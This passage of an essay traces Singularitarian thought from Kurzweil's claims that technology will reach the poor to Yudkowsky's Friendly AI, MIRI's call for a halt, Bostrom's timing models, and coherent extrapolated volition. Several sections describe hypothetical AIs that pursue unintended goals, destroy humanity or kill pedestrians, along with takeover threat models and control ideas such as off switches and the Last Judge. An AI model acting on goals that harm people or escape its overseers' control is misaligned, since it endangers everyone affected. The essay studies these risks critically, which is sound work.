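Unlike phones and chatbots, most of what poor people lack is not information technology. Kurzweil raised this objection himself in a television interview, Solman (2012), *Will Technology Help or Hinder the Gap Between the Haves and Have-Nots?*, admitting that "you can't eat your cell phone". He answered that everything else would become information technology too. People would print clothes and house parts on 3D printers, and nanotechnology would give them clean water and cheap solar power. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), his later book predicts that by the late 2020s vertical farming will make food far cheaper and printed buildings will end housing shortages. Neither outcome looks close at the end of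 2026.

Energy is his strongest case. He calculated that 0.03 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would meet the world's energy needs in 2030. The investment bank Lazard estimated that the cost of electricity from new solar plants fell from $359 a megawatt-hour in 2009 to $40 in 2019, or about 20 percent a year. This is much slower than the halving he expected of information technology. But a household needs only so much electricity, so the poor can have enough without spending as much as the rich.

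A 3D printer can make a house cheaper to build, but it can't create more land near a city centre. If everyone's income rises tenfold, everyone can bid ten times as much for the same plot, and the richest bidder still gets it. Cheaper goods may even raise land prices, because they leave people with more money to bid.

Kurzweil's best reply is that location will matter less. Virtual meetings had already replaced most of the travel his company once needed, and he expected virtual reality to go much further. A reader commenting on Econlib (2005) objected that location seemed to matter more than ever, despite email and telecommuting. Remote work has since weakened that objection, but land in big cities is still expensive.

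Medicines are harder to classify, but Kurzweil called drugs "essentially an information technology" whose price-performance doubles every year. His evidence was AIDS treatment, which at first worked poorly and cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year. By 2005 it worked reasonably well and cost about a hundred dollars in poor countries.

The price did fall, but mainly because a competitor entered the market after long campaigns against the patent holders' prices. A patent gives one company control over the price of a drug, so the cost of making a pill can drop without patients paying any less. In 2000 a year of combination treatment still cost more than $10,000. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla, which made unpatented copies, offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. Manufacturing had not become thirty times more efficient in that time. Even a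 hundred dollars was too much for many patients, and foreign governments and international funds paid for much of their treatment.

Kurzweil conceded part of this. He called it tragic that rich countries had not shared the drugs sooner, and wrote that millions of people had died as a result.

### What the wait costs

Those deaths are also the clearest evidence that late access can do lasting harm. A patient who dies in the third year of a ten-year lag does not benefit when access finally comes. One of Solman's readers, John Henne, wrote about a 55-year-old neighbour with a nerve disease who used a wheelchair, had no health insurance and could not afford a smartphone. Kurzweil advised looking at progress over decades, which is a reasonable way to study history but does little to help people in the neighbour's position.

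For people who survive the wait, the harm depends on how far behind they are. Leidich (2017), in *Is the Singularity Steering us Toward the Greatest Inequality in History?*, warned that exponential growth turns small gaps into enormous ones. If two quantities start at 1 and 2 and both double a hundred times, the difference grows to about 1.27 × 10³⁰. This proves less than it seems to, because the larger quantity is still only twice the smaller, and whoever is behind reaches the leader's present position after one more doubling.

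The ratio of the leader's power to a follower's becomes large when the lag is long compared with the doubling time. If a technology doubles in power every d years, someone who is L years behind has 2^(−L/d) times the leader's power. With yearly doubling, a follower has about a thousandth of the leader's power after a ten-year lag and about a sixth after a lag of two and a half years. The shrinking lags Kurzweil describes would therefore narrow the gap considerably if the doubling time stayed at a year, but in an intelligence explosion it would be shorter. If capability doubled every month, a lag of two and a half years would put the leader ahead by a factor of about a billion.

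Getting a technology late matters much more when people use it to compete than when they use it only for themselves. An old painkiller works as well as it did before anyone invented a better one. Kurzweil gave an example of the competitive case, seemingly without noticing the problem. Leon Fuerth, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, had predicted that most Americans would not accept an elite uploading itself into a "cyberspace paradise". Kurzweil replied that enhancement would not stay with an elite. He added that it was easy to predict who would win any public debate about it, since people with enhanced intelligence would be far better debaters. If so, the first people to be enhanced could set the rules for everyone else before the others could afford enhancement.

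### Intelligence bought by the unit

Enhanced intelligence also differs from a phone because a buyer can always use more of it. Kurzweil expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud, probably in the 2030s. He thinks that the human neocortex contains about 300 million pattern-recognising modules and that someone who needs a billion for a difficult task will rent the rest.

After hearing Kurzweil speak, VentureBeat's writer asked him what would stop the rich from renting more capacity. Kurzweil said the extra capacity would be as accessible to everyone as a smartphone is now. The writer was not persuaded, and wondered whether the poor could multiply their brainpower only by five or ten, while he could multiply his by fifty and a plutocrat by a thousand.

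A falling price for computing doesn't change the ratio between what richer and poorer people can buy. If a unit of computing costs p and a person spends b, that person gets b/p units. Someone who spends a thousand times as much gets a thousand times as many units, whatever p is. Phones were different because hardly anyone wants a thousand of them. Once a rich person has one good phone, the gap can only narrow as other people get theirs.

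Kurzweil could argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to what a person can do. If the rich have a thousand times more computing power than the poor, they are about ten doublings ahead. A thousandfold fall in price would give everyone about ten more doublings. The poor would reach the level where the rich had started, which is a real gain, but the rich would still be ten doublings ahead. On this argument, falling prices would raise the minimum without bringing equality, and the remaining gap could decide a lawsuit, an auction or an election campaign.

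In the interview with Solman, Kurzweil more or less accepted this. He expected incomes to keep varying and richer people to buy "more unique forms of proprietary information", while free, open-source designs allowed everyone else to live very well. He promised a shared benefit without promising an equal say.

### Income, ownership and public provision

Even a higher minimum depends on what people earn as well as on what things cost. Kurzweil pointed out that developing economies were growing by over 6 percent a year, against a world average of 4 percent, and that extreme poverty in East Asia and the Pacific had fallen by 43 percent since 1990. These gains came largely from rising incomes in countries such as China, where hundreds of millions of people moved into better-paid work. David Wood's blog, dw2blog, describes how automation could reverse this. Machines might produce everything people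 need, while most people could no longer find work that paid enough to buy it. Goods become less affordable if wages fall faster than prices.

People who own shares in the machines would not have this problem, so access to a product is a poor substitute for ownership. Someone who uses a free chatbot gets its answers but no part of the profits, and cannot stop the company from changing or withdrawing it. Poor people have so far had some protection because their countries needed them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* presents the argument that democracies redistribute wealth partly out of geopolitical self-interest, since national power depends on a strong economy. A government whose economy ran on machines would have less of this incentive to look after its citizens.

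James Hughes, the sociologist who criticised the Singularitarians as elitist, argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that governments should make sure enhancements are safe and then make them available to everyone, including through public health care. He is the best-known of the technoprogressives, transhumanists who want democratic states to regulate new technologies and share out their benefits. On Hughes's view, falling prices make universal provision affordable but don't bring it about.

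The market's defenders can reply that if early versions of a product are expensive and work badly, a government that buys them for everyone wastes a fortune on something that will soon be obsolete. It may do better to wait while rich customers pay for the development. This is a good argument about phones but a bad one about AIDS drugs, which were saving lives in rich countries for years while they were still too expensive for most of the people who needed them. Governments have the strongest case for stepping in when a product already works, delay does permanent damage, and a patent or a shortage keeps the price up.

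Kurzweil has moved some way towards this position. A review reposted by Newskira quotes his 2024 book as calling for "smart government policies" to ensure that prosperity is broadly shared. The reviewer asks why people should expect new goods to be distributed fairly when the world has ample food but so many still go without. Honigmann reports that Kurzweil also wrote that the powers of AI should be "equally distributed", while dismissing as a misunderstanding the idea that wealthy elites would hoard the new abundance. Honigmann asked whether Kurzweil had ever met any of the wealthy elite, and observed that political systems have not been getting exponentially better at dealing with the losers from new technology.

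Public provision also leaves people out, because a democratic state answers to its own citizens. A generous health service in Sweden does nothing for someone in Chad, and the countries where the fewest people are online also have the least money to spend on their people. Rich governments will sometimes pay for foreigners' treatment on a large scale, as the AIDS programmes show, but those programmes started only after millions had died, and their patients still depend on budgets that foreign politicians can cut.

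## Why a good outcome stopped being taken for granted

Neither markets nor governments can spread the benefits of a superintelligence that has no use for people. In the 1990s Yudkowsky saw little need to worry about this, because he believed a more intelligent being would also be more ethical. He gave up that belief between about 1998 and 2003. The organisation he co-founded to hasten the Singularity now campaigns to stop it, and other people now make his old arguments for speed.

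### The belief that intelligence brings goodness

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, based the belief on the claim that questions of morality are questions of truth. He argued that a mind redesigns itself many times as it becomes more intelligent, and checks each of its goals against everything else it knows. He thought that, just as true beliefs survive this process better than false ones, goals with good reasons behind them would outlast goals that somebody had merely programmed in. Once an arbitrary goal faded, nothing would bring it back. He saw an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals were certain to prevail, and he mocked people who expected their superintelligent selves to still enjoy chocolate.

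A more intelligent mind is better at noticing its false beliefs, but it won't necessarily have better goals. It could know every fact about chocolate and still want to make as much of it as possible, because that goal isn't a belief that could turn out to be false. Even if there are moral facts, a mind might know that something is wrong and not care, as seems to be true of some criminals. In 2012 Bostrom named this view the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Some philosophers reply that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least a little moved to avoid it. But they developed that view by thinking about human beings, and it may not hold for a mind with a very different origin.

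The belief did not guarantee human survival either. Yudkowsky admitted that when he had called superintelligences ethical, he had no idea what the word meant. He thought humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligences would need our atoms, whether they would consider us valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they needed the atoms and did not value us, we would die. He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question.

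In his September 1998 post about Vinge's influence on him, Yudkowsky said he used to assume that ethical superintelligences would let him live and make him one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He added that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly depend on whether the chances of the various outcomes were 0 or 90 percent.

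The "Shiva-Singularity" of the Principles, which exterminates humanity, follows from this position. Only the superintelligence itself could gain from it. At this stage, then, Yudkowsky could describe the Singularity as humanity's common goal without claiming that it would benefit humanity.

### The early case for speed

Yudkowsky still wanted the Singularity to come soon. In the Principles, he cited 150,000 deaths a day, or about 55 million a year. If a superintelligence could end disease and ageing, each day of delay would mean another 150,000 deaths. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until it arrived.

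His other main reason was that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology. He argued that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, that only the superintelligence could have a conscience, and that leaving the choice to a later generation would not change the options.

The argument from daily deaths works only if haste does not make the outcome worse. Suppose a superintelligence will either save everyone or kill everyone, with even chances. There were about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so a year's delay loses about 27 million lives on average, half of the year's deaths. If the builders use that year to raise the chance of success by one percentage point, they save 61 million on average. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance by about half a point or more. But as long as Yudkowsky believed that ethics came with intelligence, he saw no way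 for the builders to improve the odds, so he thought delay would only lose lives.

He therefore opposed slowing any technology down, even nanotechnology, under the principle of Nonsuppression, and compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tires. A ban in the democracies, he argued, would leave development to rogue states and terrorists. He also thought one ban would encourage others, so that anyone who campaigned for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a law against AI as well. And he did not trust himself to know which technologies the world could do without, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could produce.

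Yudkowsky objected to suppressing the development of dangerous technologies, but he favoured stopping them from spreading once they existed, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. That distinction makes some sense for bombs, because the first one did not destroy the world, but controls on the spread of superintelligence would come too late if the first one killed everyone.

### Goals that the designers have to supply

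In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky started from the observation that human motives are complicated products of evolution. He wrote that they will no more appear in a program by themselves than pizzas will grow on palm trees.

He asked readers to imagine punching a young AI in the nose. A human would punch back without thinking. The AI might conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether it should punch itself regularly. To invent retaliation, it would have to work out that the attacker meant harm, that the target was "the AI" rather than a memory chip, and that hitting people changes what they do later. People find all this obvious because they evolved instincts for it.

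The example was meant to reassure people who feared that AIs would resent their makers and rebel. But kindness is also a human motive, and it is just as unlikely to appear on its own. Yudkowsky described a traffic-control AI whose only goal is to keep cars moving. It might start running over pedestrians without hating them, because nothing in its goal makes that bad. Similarly, an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might turn the whole solar system into computers to work on it.

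The designers therefore have to supply the goals. Yudkowsky divided their task into three problems:

- Content: the AI has to make particular decisions correctly. He assumed, provisionally, that it should fulfil people's requests and prevent pain, death and alteration that they do not want.
- Acquisition: the AI has to be able to learn what is good for people, because nobody can list every case in advance.
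- Structure: the AI has to want to learn this, and to want to correct its goals when they are mistaken.

He thought structure mattered most, because an AI with a good structure could repair errors in the content. Even a perfect list of rules would not help if the AI rewrote itself and dropped them. He rejected unbreakable commands for the same reason, writing that if the AI ever stops wanting to be friendly, "you've already lost".

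He had not completely abandoned his old hope, and said he would gladly accept an objective morality if one turned up. But in 1998 he had set aside the possibility that nothing has objective value, since in that case it would not matter what anyone did. In 2001 he took it seriously and asked what an AI ought to do if it were true. Friendly AI was supposed to work whether or not anything had objective value.

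### Protection against the programmers

People who design a superintelligence's goals might choose ones that suit themselves, a danger that a naturally ethical superintelligence would not have posed. Yudkowsky proposed several safeguards. The AI would treat the programmers' statements as evidence about what is good, not as the definition of it, so a programmer's typing error would not change morality. If a programmer said that some act was right, the AI would look for the reasons behind her opinion. If she had combined a sound principle with a factual mistake, it would keep the principle, correct the mistake and draw its own conclusion. A grown-up AI would give its programmers' requests no more weight than anyone else's.

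The AI's final standard would be what human beings have in common. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: the mental equipment that nearly everyone shares, abilities that vary by degree, and the beliefs and experiences that make up a personality. The AI was to base its morality on the first two and leave out the programmer's personality. He argued that when the wishes of all humanity are added up, selfish ones mostly cancel because each favors a different person, while altruistic ones reinforce one another like the light waves in a laser.

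He gave the example of two children with a candy bar. The boy says he should have all of it, and the girl says they should split it evenly. Giving him three quarters would be a compromise, but it would not be fair. Likewise, if 95 percent of humanity agrees that equal shares are fair, the other 5 percent do not get a larger share just because each of them wants the whole solar system.

Yudkowsky wanted anything a person could gain or lose from remaining flaws in the design to be tiny next to "the baseline gain shared by all humans". This made shared benefit part of the specification, which goes well beyond the shared fate that the Principles required. His method also gives everyone's moral intuitions some weight, though people don't get to vote on the result.

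Selfish individuals' wishes cancel out better than those of loyal groups. If a billion people want the best for their nation and ten million want the best for theirs, the two wishes do not cancel. Yudkowsky could reply that nationality belongs to the personality layer, but then somebody has to decide where that layer begins. The safeguards also depend on the programmers' honesty. The programmers have to give the young AI its initial preference for independence from them, and a team that wanted to rule the world could leave it out. The design offers almost no protection against malicious programmers, though it offers some against the mistakes of well-meaning ones.

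Yudkowsky still opposed regulation. He expected politicians to demand unbreakable rules, which he thought would fail, and he doubted that a court could check whether a design was really friendly. He also argued that waiting would make things worse. Better computers would reduce the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it friendly, so eventually someone who understood neither problem might build one by brute force. When the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that humanity relinquish such technologies, Yudkowsky replied that he would first like to see it give up nuclear weapons, as a test case.

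### Ten million years against one percentage point

Once builders can affect the outcome, they may have to choose between speed and safety. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with what looks like the most extreme case for speed ever made. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² operations a second from each star and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support

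10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling these galaxies costs roughly 10²⁹ possible lives. With ordinary biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

But Bostrom concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

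A simple model gives his result. Let T be the number of years for which the resources last, p the chance that humanity survives to use them, and Δ the increase in that chance from a delay of d years. The delay is worthwhile if

(p + Δ)(T − d) > pT, or d < ΔT/(p + Δ).

If T is one billion years and Δ is 0.01, the limit is 10 million years when the delay raises the chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent, and longer when survival remains uncertain. For example, the limit is 19.6 million years if the delay raises the chance from 50 to 51 percent.

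The model leaves out the other dangers that might destroy humanity in the meantime, which were Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying. If those dangers, such as a nanotechnology war, carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year, they cancel the gain from 50 to 51 percent in about 20 years. Bostrom's argument shows that safety should come first for anyone who counts possible future people, but it does not show that waiting is safer.

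Bostrom's calculation also changes who "all humanity" refers to, because nearly everyone it counts has not been born. Everyone now alive would be dead long before a delay of even a few centuries ended. Bostrom wrote that for people who care mainly about those who already exist, the survival of the species is not enough. They have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age during the wait. He argued that they should therefore give much more weight to speed.

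### From acceleration to a halt

MIRI dates its change of direction to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that aligning a superintelligent AI with human values would be a problem. The Institute then put most of its research effort into solving this problem. By 2020 its leaders doubted that they or anyone else would succeed in time. MIRI now says that the default outcome of superintelligence is human extinction and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until researchers have solved the problem.

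In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made this case to the public in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of their pessimism comes from how companies now make AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had imagined programmers designing an AI's goals. Today's engineers instead train huge networks on data and reward them for good results, but they cannot specify what goals the finished system will have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from what its makers intended, and they think people would not get a second try with a superintelligence.

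Their remedy is a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky would have fought suppression on this scale in 2000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft treaty that combines legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, because training the most capable systems takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. They concede that new methods could weaken it, much as Yudkowsky warned in 2001 about improving computers, and that the political will does not yet exist.

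Support for such a halt has grown. According to *A long list of public figures are calling for a ban*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, the Statement on Superintelligence, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and has public support. Its signatories in October 2025 included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the businessman Richard Branson and the musician will.i.am. By autumn 2026, MIRI could also point to AI company heads and more than a thousand employees who had called for a possible slowdown.

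The demand for public support was new. Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that would respect everyone, but he never proposed asking the public whether to build it.

### The people who still favour speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement that started on Twitter in 2022 and wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who at first wrote as "Beff Jezos". The investor Marc Andreessen, a prominent supporter, argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI down costs lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. This is Yudkowsky's argument from daily deaths, and it too counts the people AI would save but leaves out those it might kill. Verdon and his fellow founders also said they had no special loyalty to biological life. On that view, the spread of intelligence might count as a success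 even if humans did not survive, which is close to what Yudkowsky thought in 1998.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the risk back into the calculation. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Building it at once then increases average life expectancy if the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies

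(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97 percent.

Few people would accept a 97 percent chance of dying today for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. The calculation sets the highest acceptable risk of death at 97 percent because it counts the thousandth year of life as worth as much as the next one. If the value of a life rises only with the square root of its length, that threshold drops to 83 percent. If superintelligence adds just 20 years, the threshold is 33 percent.

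These thresholds apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The delays below are the best ones given his life expectancies and a risk that falls by a fixed percentage each year.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
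| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when research progresses slowly, unless the risk is very high, and a short wait is enough when it progresses quickly. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before its full use, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

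The results depend heavily on what happens without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the 9.4-year delay in the middle of the table would grow to about 15 years. The results also leave out future generations, who would account for almost all of what matters by the reasoning of Bostrom's 2003 paper. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that anyone looking for the best date overall would have to consider other important factors.

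In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls Bostrom's 2026 paper accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom set out to consider, but at 58 he fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, and he does not want to take that risk.

### Which side keeps the original ideal

The accelerationists have kept the older programme. They want speed, distrust regulation, and point to the people who are dying now. MIRI has rejected Nonsuppression and works against any Singularity in the near future. Its leaders might still barely qualify as Singularitarians, since the Principles allow for people who advocate only a particular kind of Singularity, and Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

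If the ideal is for everyone to benefit, MIRI's position fits it better as long as the risk is anywhere near as high as MIRI believes. An early superintelligence that kills everyone benefits nobody, and people who would accept that outcome for the sake of intelligence itself have abandoned the ideal. But a fifty-year halt would also exclude most people now alive from the benefits, including nearly everyone who is old or sick. Bostrom's paper seriously challenges MIRI because he asks what those people would lose.

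No single launch date is best for all of humanity. In the table's middle case, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. On Bostrom's assumptions, someone who expects to live another five years should then want to launch immediately, while someone who expects another sixty should want to wait nearly thirteen years. Launching today would risk the younger person's life to give the older one a chance. The signatories of the 2025 Statement would at least let the public decide whether to take that risk, a choice people don't get under either an early launch by a company or the 2001 plan.

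## Coherent extrapolated volition: a goal drawn from everyone's wishes

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, a Friendly AI would base its morality on what people have in common, but someone still had to decide which wishes were shared and which belonged to one personality or nation. In May 2004 he tried to take that decision away from the programmers with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the movement's most exact attempt to turn the ideal of benefiting all humanity into a design. A superintelligence would work out what every living person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and would act where those wishes agreed.

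The CEV proposal was unfinished. Yudkowsky joked that the paper would be out of date within weeks, then reported that it had taken two days. He thought choosing a good goal was harder in theory than keeping a well-specified goal stable while the AI rewrote itself. He considered the hardest part to be designing a framework for the goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. Because the choice of goal was fun to argue about and distracted people from the harder work, he asked members of his mailing list to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute for every 48 hours they spent speculating about what CEV would do.

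### Fred and the two boxes

In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and his wish for box B his "volition", because Fred wanted box A only for the diamond. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could hand him box B, tell him where the diamond is, secretly move the diamond to box A, or let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

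To extrapolate somebody's volition is to work out what they would want if they were different in certain ways. Yudkowsky's formula contains four changes:

- Knew more: Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- Thought faster: with another week to think, he might find a simpler way to get what he wants.
- Were more the people we wished we were: he would drop wishes that conflict with the kind of person he hopes to become.
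- Had grown up farther together: he would have spent longer living and arguing with everyone else, and they would have changed one another's minds.

The third change can reverse what a person says he wants. Suppose Fred hates Steve, decides to murder him, and makes up the explanation that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

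He proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such a conclusion. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone opened the boxes. His wish to spare Steve is at a medium distance, because it might take years of education and argument to convince him. A wish at a long distance would be one he could not understand.

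Yudkowsky did not want people to do this to one another, because humans are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He thought a friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He allowed the AI to go further because it would have neither weakness, though its designers would have to prove that.

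### Agreement, and why preventing takes less of it

The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and look for coherence, meaning strong and clear agreement that no equally strong disagreement cancels. A majority would not automatically prevail. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent. He gave no formula, but if influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, the 10 percent would need a preference more than six times as strong to prevail.

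Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. In his example, there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this was a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The difference makes sense because a prohibition usually leaves more options open. One can measure this in bits, where one bit is the influence needed to choose between two equally likely outcomes. If there are a hundred equally likely futures, ruling out one of them takes log₂(100/99), or about 0.01 bits. Steering the world into one future takes log₂100, or about 6.6 bits, because it rules out the other ninety-nine. A mistaken but narrow prohibition therefore does less damage than a mistaken command.

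Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI should leave the choice open for them to make later. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down, and never force an answer.

### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts with. Its first task is to find out what people would want in its place, which might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or no superintelligence at all. The programmers therefore only need a starting procedure good enough to find a better one, and don't have to answer every moral question correctly themselves.

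He hoped people would choose something modest. He imagined a few background rules that anyone could learn, like the present rule that people age and die. The AI would give humanity emergency first aid and then leave it to grow up. As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could simply vote.

Two days later, he revised the proposal to make the starting procedure easier to replace. He worried that if every change required a compromise, nobody could ever remove that requirement. He therefore made his rules about coherence optional, including the one that makes it easier to prevent an outcome than to impose one, and wanted a large enough agreement to be able to rewrite everything. This makes the programmers' mistakes easier to correct, but it also removes much of the protection the rules had given minorities.

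### The Last Judge

The procedure might work as the programmers designed it and still produce something horrible. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no.

The judge would have a difficult job, because even a good future would contain something shocking. Yudkowsky compared it to showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. A judge from 1800 might have rejected that future, though it was much better than his own time, because it included interracial marriage. Even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from that, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

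The judge can stop the AI but can't adjust the outcome. As Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not". A programmer who corrects the outcome until it looks right has chosen it for everyone. Refusing to launch leaves humanity where it was, but only if nobody else is about to launch something worse, and Yudkowsky expected that somebody would be.

After a refusal, the programmers could try another definition of what people want, but Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts in all and thought they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen. Choosing one of three outcomes gives them about 1.6 bits (log₂3) of influence over the future, or two bits if they can also reject all three. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of producing an outcome that suits the programmers especially well, they have a 27 percent chance of finding one in three attempts and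 an 81 percent chance in sixteen.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account of the idea on Arbital, adds a technical reason for limiting the number of attempts, because after a dozen, the one that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. It also suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome.

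### Why everyone alive gets the same weight

Yudkowsky called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Samantha Atkins, the list member who had questioned his wealth example, asked whether a rare wise person might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. He replied that someone would first have to define wisdom, and that if the programmers did so, they would be taking over the world by proxy, just as al-Qaeda's programmers would be if they chose who was wise. He also argued that if even the best people are not good enough, the AI will have to extrapolate their wishes too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone's.

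Arbital gives the more practical reason that people can agree on a method before they know its result. Suppose two honest physicists disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a number in between, but they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. Likewise, people who expect their extrapolated wishes to differ might still agree to count everyone's, because nobody has a good argument for giving a rival more weight.

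A commenter on the account disputes this, arguing that people could also make a case for weighting by present influence or for including everyone who has ever lived. The commenter also calls equal weights an odd way to avoid a fight, because they greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved. I think the objection succeeds against equal weights as a way to avoid a fight. It doesn't answer the moral case for them, which is that people who all bear the risk of a project should not lose their say because they are poor.

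Yudkowsky wanted to start from a collective decision, although giving everyone equal weight might suggest granting each person a separate wish. A system of individual wishes would fix the rules for how those wishes interact, and no collective body would exist to change the rules. If people start with a collective decision, they can still choose an individual system later.

Yudkowsky also gave the example of a six-month-old infant, who has no wish to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's own mind might turn it into a "super-infant". Its parents want it to grow up, but under a strictly individual system their wishes wouldn't count. He admitted that people of the distant future might think him wrong to interfere.

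The argument is weaker than it looks, because a collective system can also lead to decisions that can't be reversed. A minority can become independent only if the others agree, and a majority could vote to exclude the minority permanently.

### When 80 percent want something terrible

Yudkowsky himself raised the case in which only 20 percent of people would still care about kindness after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might pass a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They might also rewrite the procedure to leave out the 20 percent, or make sure that this minority grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility".

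If strength of feeling counts, the 20 percent could block the torture rule by caring more than four times as much as the majority. Arbital uses this to reassure vegans, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them anything else. But this protection fails if the majority badly wants something the minority abhors, such as ruling as gods over artificial slaves. It may also fail under Yudkowsky's revised plan, which lets a large enough majority change how the AI counts wishes.

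Christian Rovner, a reader with libertarian views, thought some rights should hold whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. If most of extrapolated humanity does not believe in them, he argued, a bill of rights written in advance lets the programmers overrule humanity. He expected people to adopt a bill of rights through CEV, but he did not trust himself to write it, because he thought that if he listed ten rights he would get at least three wrong.

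He was right that a bill of rights is the programmers' choice, but giving everyone an equal vote is also their choice, and he was willing to make that one for humanity. By his own reasoning, a narrow prohibition gives the programmers little influence. A rule that nobody may lose their vote would be closer to an off switch than to a steering wheel. Making the rule permanent would still be dangerous, for example if people learned to copy themselves and each copy kept a vote.

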